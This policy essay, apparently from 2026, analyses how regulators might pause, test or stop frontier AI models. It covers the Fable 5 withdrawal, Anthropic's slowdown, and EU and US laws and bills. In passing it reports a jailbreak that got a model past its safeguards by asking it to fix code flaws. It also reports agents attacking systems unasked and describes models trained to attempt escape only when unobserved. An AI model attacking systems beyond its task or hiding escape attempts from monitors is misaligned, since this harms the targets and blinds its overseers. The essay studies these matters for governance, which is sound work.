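Compute, loss and a capability index are each good enough to support a request for information, because a false alarm at that stage only takes up some of the developer's staff time. Using all three would catch models that any one of them misses. Sudden changes in the speed of research, or in the share of research that AI leads, should also be enough to support a request, since a regulator can only find out what they mean by asking.

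The regulator could require safeguards that users barely notice once hard tests no longer rule out a dangerous ability. It would need independent testers, because a developer could get a clean result by not testing thoroughly. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's who could test models before release. That would help with the weakest column in the table, provided that the companies can't choose what the evaluators publish or whom they tell.

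Stopping a release requires stronger evidence, and no score on a general index would be enough. It would probably be enough to show that the model guided novices through the hardest safe tasks and that independent testers could repeatedly defeat its safeguards.

Stopping a training run is harder to justify, because nobody can test the finished model yet. The proxies available that early track danger worst. A regulator could partly address this by using loss to decide when to test instead of when to stop for good. For example, developers might have to pause for tests each time loss fell by 0.02, which at OpenAI's recent pace would happen about every seven weeks. The results would determine whether training resumed. Auditors would still have to watch for manipulated losses, and the schedule would need a second trigger for gains from reinforcement learning, perhaps a rise of a few points on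 a capability index.

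## What early action costs and whether it can be undone

A pause for testing has a downside even when the model turns out to be harmless, so a regulator has to consider what the pause would gain. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, gave a general answer by studying irreversible decisions such as building on wild land. A government that waits can still build later, but it can't get the wilderness back once it has built. If it expects to learn more about the land's worth, waiting has a value of its own, called option value. Even a government that cares only about average results should count this value.

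Suppose a new product has a 5% chance of causing harm that costs 100. A permanent ban would cost 20 in lost benefits, and a pause would cost 1.

| Choice | Cost if harmless (95%) | Cost if harmful (5%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the product | 0 | 100 | 5 |
| Ban it permanently | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Pause, learn the truth, then allow or ban | 1 | 21 | 2 |
| Pause, learn nothing, then allow | 1 | 101 | 6 |

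Pausing has the lowest expected loss if it reveals whether the product is harmful, because the regulator then bans it only if it is. If the pause reveals nothing, the regulator allows the product and the pause has added a loss of 1. Most real pauses fall between these cases. If a pause has a chance *d* of exposing a real danger and never raises a false alarm, the expected loss is 6 − 4*d*, so pausing is better than allowing the product only when *d* is above 25%.

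A pause therefore helps only through what people learn or fix during it. If the developer used the time to build a safeguard that halved the harm, the expected cost would be 3.5 even if nobody learned whether the danger was real.

The case for pausing first also depends on whether anyone can undo a release. Suppose the regulator allows the product, watches it, and bans it at the first sign of trouble, when a tenth of the harm has occurred. The expected cost is 5% of (10 + 20), or 1.5, which is less than the cost of pausing first. This works only if the harm builds up gradually and somebody can still recall the product.

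### The June order and the withdrawal of Fable 5

On paper, the American government created a kind of pause on 2 June 2026 that imposes little burden and yields information. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

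An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but President Trump rejected it because he thought it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agencies had until 1 August to set up the tests and the voluntary scheme.

The government forced a model off the market ten days after the order, before the tests existed. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It was the general-use version of Claude Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, and had safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from using those abilities. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes what happened next. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had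 found a way past the safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials. The next morning, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It used export controls to bar every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to switch the models off for everyone to be sure of complying. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

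The letter cited national security but gave no details, and the two sides described the danger very differently. Anthropic understood that somebody had shown the government a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular set of code and fix the flaws. The flaws in the demonstration Anthropic reviewed were minor and already known, and the company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were equally capable. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions an ordinary defender would ask.

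According to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5*, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted reluctantly when Amodei refused. The news site Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. That would have been a much stronger reason to act quickly, but it was unclear what evidence the officials had.

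On 26 June the department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos again, Fortune (2026) reported. It lifted the controls on both models four days later. In return, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell officials about malicious activity, and to contribute to standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Fable became available again on 1 July, though The Decoder notes that Mythos stayed limited to the American organisations approved in June.

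According to Tom's Hardware, one new filter ended the 18-day standoff by blocking the technique Amazon's researchers had found. The Commerce Department's testing centre reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted. The withdrawal did lead to the filter, but Anthropic could probably have built it while Fable stayed on sale. If Sacks is right that the company refused to act, it needed some pressure, but a deadline for the fix would have been milder. If Anthropic is right about rival models, attackers lost very little when Fable was withdrawn.

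The dispute also showed that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, a gap the government could have filled beforehand. Anthropic later pointed this out and published a draft scale. Without an agreed scale, Anthropic could call the finding trivial, officials could call it a threat to national security, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

Most of the direct disruption ended when access returned. Customers had to move their work to other models for 18 days, and organisations that used Mythos to find flaws in their own systems went without it for about two weeks. They could still use Anthropic's other models, much as most Americans could still get other COVID-19 vaccines during the Johnson & Johnson pause in 2021.

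### A licence in practice

The effect on later releases may last longer. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and on 8 July the administration cleared it for a broad launch. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that several steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. Companies had seen what happened to Anthropic, so they could hardly treat a request as optional. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects that Congress never authorised such a system and that the president could secretly use it to favour friendly companies.

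The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, the Lawfare analysis *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still didn't know, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

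"Licensing" seems a fair description of how the companies behave, though no statute requires a licence. The secrecy also makes it impossible to judge whether these pauses are worthwhile. The government may have discovered something important about GPT-5.6 in those 12 days, or it may have delayed the launch without learning anything.

### Anthropic's voluntary slowdown

On 30 November Anthropic announced measures to slow its own work. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted them. The company postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also halted the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). As an experiment, it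 will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

Amodei's argument for slowing down resembles the economists' argument for waiting. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and attack computer systems, so researchers can study how they go wrong. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

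Amodei also worried that little time might be left. Earlier in the year, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems, including Hugging Face's, that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He still opposes a complete stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls it "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so large.

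Anthropic's own measures would gain far less than a year. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated their effects using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Keeping up the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

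*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers would keep working with the previous AI model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse. Sixty days is the shortest wait that Amodei wants the law to require, and it would delay superintelligence by only about four months. These figures come from one uncertain model of a process that nobody has observed, but the 14-day estimate would have to be too low by a factor of ten for the delay to reach a year.

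They also measure only the slowdown in AI development, and the six-week delay may be more useful for the work done during it. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from building models to safety and security projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). If 100 people spent only those six weeks on safety, that would come to about 12 years of one person's work. Anthropic could have reassigned them without the delay, but it would have been harder to spare them in the middle of a large training run.

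The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the offer is hopelessly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that an AI nobody can stop is six generations of Claude away. Six waits of 14 days would delay it by 84 days. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to about 50. After reading the new essay, he thought 85 would have been more accurate. He wants Anthropic to stop, whatever its competitors do.

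Much of this disagreement is about the probability of disaster. At 5%, the expected loss in the worked example is 5 if the product is allowed and 20 if it is banned. At 50%, the expected loss from allowing it rises to 50, so a ban is far better. A pause that yields no information before the product goes ahead raises that loss to 51. Häggström considers catastrophe likely, so he sees two-week waits as close to useless. Someone who puts the probability at 5% could object only that two weeks is too short to learn much. The example leaves out competitors. If other companies built the same AI a few months later, a halt by Anthropic would bring the same loss as the ban but avert only part of the harm.

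### What nobody can take back

A pause can do permanent harm too. If a future model would lead to a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year, a six-week delay would mean about 1,150 more deaths. Amodei wrote in September that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But critics of Anthropic's delay can't say both that it hardly slows AI down and that it sacrifices great benefits. If useful abilities arrive two or three days late, as Lifland estimates for dangerous ones, the number of additional deaths in this example falls to about 70.

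The same applies to ground lost to rivals. A company that falls two or three days behind can catch up, and investors don't seem to have been alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, though one day's trading is weak evidence about long-run costs. A long halt would be harder to recover from. Amodei argues that Anthropic can raise safety standards across the industry more effectively from the lead. He concedes that it can also do so to some extent from behind, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a reason not to race for first place. Mowshowitz's argument seems right for competition between American companies, but it doesn't answer Amodei's worry about authoritarian states.

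Temporary rules can also become permanent. In the worked example, a pause might become a ban even after the product has proved harmless. The pause is still better than allowing the product as long as the chance of that is below about 16%. Saccharin carried its warning label for 23 years, so the danger is real. An end date would help, because the restriction would then lapse unless the authority renewed it on new evidence.

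The June controls on Fable ended quickly, but an official told Axios that any future model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. If that level stays fixed while models improve, the requirement will soon cover ordinary products.

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of an irreversible step. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they are public. Anthropic could switch Fable off within hours because the model ran on computers the company controlled or rented. Nobody could have done that if thousands of people had already downloaded it. By the logic of option value, a government should insist most firmly on testing before a developer publishes weights, and can be less strict about a model the developer can withdraw.

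Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the American framework takes a hands-off approach to open models. One practical reason is that many of the strongest come from Chinese companies that would not cooperate with a voluntary American scheme. But this means that the government delays the release of closed models, which it could reverse most easily.

Open models also limit how long a delay by a few companies can matter. Suppose the best open models are about three months behind the best closed models on sale. If the leading companies hold back a new ability, people who want to misuse it may have to wait only about three months for a downloadable version whose safeguards they can remove. An 18-day withdrawal uses up a fifth of that lead, and a six-week delay uses up nearly half.

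The leading companies may be further ahead of open developers than their released models suggest, because they also have stronger models that they haven't released. Open developers partly learn from closed models, so they might slow down if the leaders did. But a lead of a few months is enough only for jobs that take weeks, such as building a filter or repairing the software flaws that a new model has found. It is too short to develop most new vaccines, and much too short for the year or two that Amodei wants for alignment research. Getting that much time would require open developers, including those in China, to slow down as well.

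In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to make it possible to deliberately slow the whole frontier of AI development. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), said that society may need "the option to buy time" but lacks the technical and governance tools to do it. Developing those tools would cost far less than a long pause and would not commit anyone to using them. It would also take time, so governments would have to start before they knew whether they needed to slow AI down.

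## Who must produce the evidence and who may act on it

A government that wants the option of slowing AI down has to write rules for using that option. A complete trigger specifies the indicator to watch, the level that calls for action, the decision-maker, the action, the time limit and the route of appeal. The FDA's power to order drug label changes has all six, including a timetable that settles most disputes in about 90 days. The order that took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 specified what Anthropic had to do but gave no details of the danger, so outsiders couldn't tell what level the danger had reached or what would end the ban.

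If a law sets a level but doesn't say who decides whether a model has reached it, the developer decides by default. Most American AI law now works this way.

### Europe's presumption of systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the most complete trigger of the AI laws now in force. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

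Under the AI Act, the developer can rebut the presumption with "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception. It has to persuade the Commission, and the duties continue if the developer fails to do so. In American merger law, the government still has to persuade the court after a rebuttal.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. To issue an alert, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete Union-wide risk, a standard about as low as the one a drug regulator must meet to declare a safety signal.

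The Commission's powers then increase in steps, much as the FDA's do. It can ask for documents, then evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where necessary. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts.

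Under the Act's timetable, developers' duties began on 2 August 2025 and the Commission could enforce them a year later. The courts have therefore had little time to decide how much evidence a "serious and substantiated concern" requires.

### State laws that collect evidence

California, New York and Illinois require AI developers to produce evidence but give officials little power to act on it. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the main duties in Illinois start a year later. All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*),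 which is ten times the European figure.

The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* The attorney general can seek fines from developers that don't comply.

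New York's legislature amended its law to match California's more closely (KPMG, *State AI Safety Laws*). Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, consider the remaining differences minor but meaningful. New York set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office to oversee developers.

Illinois went further by requiring annual independent third-party audits. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that no other American jurisdiction does this. New York had passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The Illinois auditors check whether a company follows its own framework, so a company that promised very little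 could pass easily.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* records that the idea of publishing safety frameworks is spreading, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. These laws make companies hand over evidence before anyone has proved a risk, which is much of what the EPA could not do under the old Toxic Substances Control Act. But they lead to disclosure and fines, not an order to stop a dangerous model.

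### Proposals to stop a model

After AI models broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026, several legislators proposed creating that missing power. The most detailed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put forward in July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". If the danger is pressing, the Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary finding.

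The provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and what the developer must do to have it lifted. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) may set a lower bar for "imminent" than the word suggests. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. That risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". The bill specifies the size of the harm but gives almost no indication of how likely it must be. On a literal reading, a model on sale today could qualify because it could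 help someone make a weapon, even if nobody is planning an attack, though a cautious judge might still want evidence of a plot.

It is also unclear whether a developer could defend itself by pointing to rival models, as Anthropic did in June. The definition covers only help with weapons that "is not publicly available", which seems to allow this defense. But the bill's exception for public information counts only sources other than AI models of this kind, which suggests that rival models would not qualify.

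A larger gap is that the emergency power covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold officials could raise but not lower. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer. The Secretary could not suspend any of those models under the bill, however dangerous it proved. The European Commission can avoid this problem by designating smaller models individually.

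Other proposals leave more to be settled:

- Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in emergencies such as a loss of control. A company that disobeyed could face fines of up to $20 million a day. The department's cybersecurity agency would decide later which models and incidents the law covers.
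- On 18 November 2026 the California government of Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, recommended state powers to order an immediate shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the official announcement, cites dozens of recent incidents.
- The next day three members of Congress outlined the SAFE AI Act. It would let the federal government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).
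- Anthropic has lobbied for a draft bill under which the Commerce Department could block a release, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reports from Politico's account. Despite the headline, nobody has to die first. The department could act on a *risk* of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.
- Dario Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Nobody would have to prove danger, though somebody would have to decide which models count.

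The table compares the laws and proposals. A dash means that the sponsor's announcement or the press account leaves the point open.

| Law or proposal | Indicator | Level | Who decides | Action | Time limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Compute, other criteria or a scientists' alert | 10^25 operations; "serious and substantiated concern" for ordering safeguards after an evaluation | European Commission | Safety duties, then safeguards or withdrawal | Developer gives notice within two weeks | Rebuttal, EU courts |
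| California SB 53 | Compute; incidents | 10^26 operations; a critical incident | Developer judges the risk, attorney general enforces | Disclosure, fines | 15 days, or 24 hours if urgent | State courts |
| New York RAISE Act | Compute; incidents | As in California | Developer, with a state oversight office | Disclosure, fines | 72 hours | State courts |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compute; audits | 10^26 operations; a breach of the developer's own framework | Developer, checked by an auditor | Disclosure, audit, fines | Audit every year | State courts |
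| FRONTIER Act | Secretary's finding, sometimes after an assessor's referral | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce Secretary | Suspension or restriction | 45 days, then 90, renewable | Hearing, federal courts |
| "Kill switch" bill | Emergency, such as loss of control | Cybersecurity agency to set | Homeland Security | Shutdown or limits | — | — |
| California's recommendations | Emergency; self-improvement | — | The state | Shutdown; cap | — | — |
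| SAFE AI Act outline | — | "Serious and immediate danger" | Federal government | Stopping the model | — | — |
| Draft backed by Anthropic | Outside evaluation | Risk of over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Commerce Department | Blocking release | — | — |
| Amodei's wait | A new frontier model | — | — | No use in research on stronger models | 60 to 90 days | — |

The sponsors have specified the action in more detail than the level that would trigger it. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can all support stopping a model in an emergency, as long as nobody defines "emergency". They will argue over the definition when somebody tries to use the power, and by then a company will have a product at stake.

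### Developers as judges

One argument for relying on developers is that they built the models, hold most of the evidence, and can run a test the same day. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and others, defends SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government checks that evidence. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Trust but Verify* calls SB 53 a "critical first step" and says California should build its capacity to evaluate models.

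Developers should produce much of the evidence, since making the state reproduce it all would be slow and wasteful. Letting them also decide what the evidence means is much harder to defend. When METR calculated that Anthropic's research had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2, Anthropic itself decided whether that counted as reaching the threshold.

A duty to report can also change the evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have to report a loss of control even if it caused no harm, so officials would learn of near misses early. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a developer could reduce its reports by training models not to escape, or by accidentally training them to try only when nobody is watching. A regulator couldn't tell which had happened from the fall in reports alone, so it also needs people who can examine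 the training.

### Embedded evaluators

Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. They would test models, examine how the company trains them, check that it keeps its safety promises, and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026. Amodei compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where government examiners sometimes work inside a bank.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them, and that the threat of heavy fines backs their work. He notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so an evaluator with the same skills earning a fifth as much would eventually apply for one, while an evaluator paid the same would depend on the company's money. He expects evaluators to be less like bank supervisors and more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting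 firm that approved Enron's books.

People in this field do move between these jobs. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its authors has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves make Karpf's concern hard to dismiss, though they don't show that the work was biased.

Karpf's comparison with banks also supports a different conclusion, that access and authority are not enough without a rule for when to use them. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 failure found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Those supervisors had the legal authority that Karpf wants evaluators to have. An evaluator who had to tell a regulator about certain results within a few days would be more useful than one who could only publish a critical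 report.

### Auditors and licensed assessors

The FRONTIER Act would give part of this job to private assessors licensed by the government. A large developer would need only an auditor to confirm that it follows its own framework, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains. A very large one, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed assessor to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary.

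"Good enough" would mean that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, weighing the probability and size of each. This is close to the expected-cost rule, and assessors, like everyone else, would lack the figures it needs. The bill also doesn't specify what to compare the model with. Suppose a model offers $50 billion a year in benefits and carries a 1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the model passes. But if customers could get $45 billion of those benefits from a safer older model, the new one adds only $5 billion for $10 billion in expected loss, and it should fail.

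The developer would choose and pay its assessor. There are about five leading developers, so an assessor that lost one as a client over a harsh report could lose a fifth of its possible business. The bill offers some protection. It bars each side from having a financial interest in the other, and an assessor that missed serious failures could lose its licence. Having the government assign assessors and pay them from a levy would be safer still. Drug companies already fund much of the FDA's work through fees, but they can't choose who reviews their drugs.

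### The state, and the fear of arbitrary shutdowns

A government body has the strongest claim to decide how much risk the public should bear, and it can read trade secrets in confidence. The usual objection is that it would be too slow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a framework that requires the Commerce Department's testing centre to evaluate models before release. The centre couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so the requirement would depend on the centre having enough staff to finish evaluations on time.

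The Institute thinks government testing could nevertheless be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. The staffing needs seem manageable. METR's detailed assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half staff 11 weeks. If five companies each released six frontier models a year and each model needed that much work, about 18 full-time specialists could do it. Recruiting those specialists from the companies would be harder than funding their salaries.

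The other objection is that officials might shut down a model for bad reasons, or favour one company over another. The Institute for Law & AI argues that even if the action against Fable was justified, it was a serious problem that officials had to improvise with powers not designed for AI and gave Anthropic no due process. The FRONTIER Act would address much of this by requiring written reasons, expiry dates and a hearing. It would also make these emergency orders the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. People who fear arbitrary shutdowns therefore have a reason to support an explicit shutdown power.

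A provisional order could expire before the evidence is ready. It would lapse after 45 days, but METR's assessment took 77. The Secretary would have to make a final finding before a study of that length was finished, or let the model back into use. Since the Secretary would bear the burden of proof at the hearing, the developer could gain by delaying the tests. Congress could fix this by pausing the 45-day period whenever a developer withheld access.

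Congress and the states also disagree about which government should act. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside assessment and incident reporting, while the SAFE AI Act would set a minimum that states could exceed. If three authorities each wrongly and independently stopped 5% of harmless models, about 14% of harmless models would be stopped at least once. This is a fair argument for giving only one authority the power to stop a model, but a much weaker one against letting several collect evidence, since a false alarm there wastes only some staff time. However, if the federal authority refuses to act, a state's power to stop a model may be the only protection left.

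### One test result under five rules

Suppose an independent laboratory asks 200 novices to do a harmless task about as difficult as growing a dangerous pathogen. Ten of the 100 with only the internet succeed, compared with 18 of the 100 who also have a new AI model with its filters switched off. The model seems to add 8 percentage points to the success rate, but the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 18. Specialists can get past the filters after two days' work. The developer wants to release the model in a month.

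| Rule | What the result would permit | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Significant risk | More testing, and a restriction only if the court accepts cautious assumptions | The regulator, that a significant risk is more likely than not |
| Precaution | A proportionate restriction now, such as release only to vetted users | The regulator, that data support the concern |
| Drug safety | Refusal before release; a larger trial and warnings after it | The developer before release; mostly the regulator afterwards |
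| Merger presumption | Blocking the release, if a law presumes danger from such a result | The regulator proves the result, the developer answers it, and the regulator must persuade at the end |
| If-then commitment | Stronger safeguards before release | The developer, to its own satisfaction |

A scientist would normally report that this trial found no statistically significant effect. A court applying the Benzene test would ask whether a significant risk is more likely than not. Someone with no earlier opinion about the model would conclude from the data that it is about 95% likely to help novices at least a little. A sceptic would start with a lower estimate but might still end above 50%.

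The regulator would have more trouble showing that this help creates a significant *risk*. If there is one serious attempt every ten years, success in the laboratory carries over fully to real attacks, and the filters stop 90% of attackers, the added risk is 0.1 × 0.08 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,250 a year. If the resulting epidemic would kill a million people, that is 800 expected deaths a year, which is clearly significant. But the developer's lawyers would ask for evidence of how often people attempt such attacks, and almost none exists. The case would depend on whether the judges accepted experts' estimates as the reputable scientific support that Justice Stevens required.

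A regulator with a precautionary statute could rely on the size of the possible harm, as the EPA did with lead. European courts reject "purely hypothetical" risks as grounds for action, but a trial with 200 people provides more evidence than that. In Europe, the authority would still have to examine the costs of restricting the model and review the measure as evidence came in. A rule like the Delaney Clause, though strict, might not apply, because it requires a test that shows an effect and this trial only suggests one.

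Drug law treats an unresolved danger differently depending on whether the drug is already on sale. A new drug with a danger this serious would probably not win approval, because the company has to show that the drug is safe. If the drug were already on sale, the FDA would more likely start by ordering another study. That trial would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference, and it could take months. An AI law that copied only the rules for drugs already on sale would reward developers for releasing a model before anyone had tested it.

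The merger approach needs a presumption, and nobody has yet written one for this kind of test. A legislature might presume that a model is dangerous if it adds at least 5 points to novices' success. For someone with no earlier opinion, the trial makes it about 73% likely that the true effect is that large, so the regulator could prove it on the balance of probabilities. The developer would then argue that its filters reduce the danger. If the court followed the Illumina ruling, the filters would only have to reduce it enough that serious harm was no longer probable, and the two sides would mainly dispute the two days the specialists needed. Without a presumption, a court that demanded a reasonable probability at every step, as in the case over Meta's purchase of Within, would almost certainly allow the model's release.

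Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, this result would have required the stricter safeguards, because the company could not have ruled out the danger. That response is sensible and the quickest of the five, but the company would have been judging its own model. SB 53 makes such promises partly enforceable, since California can fine a large developer for breaking its published framework. The FRONTIER Act would impose a similar duty nationally. But both would let a developer change its framework and publish the justification up to 30 days later, so a developer that disliked what its framework required after this trial could weaken it, release the model and justify the change afterwards.
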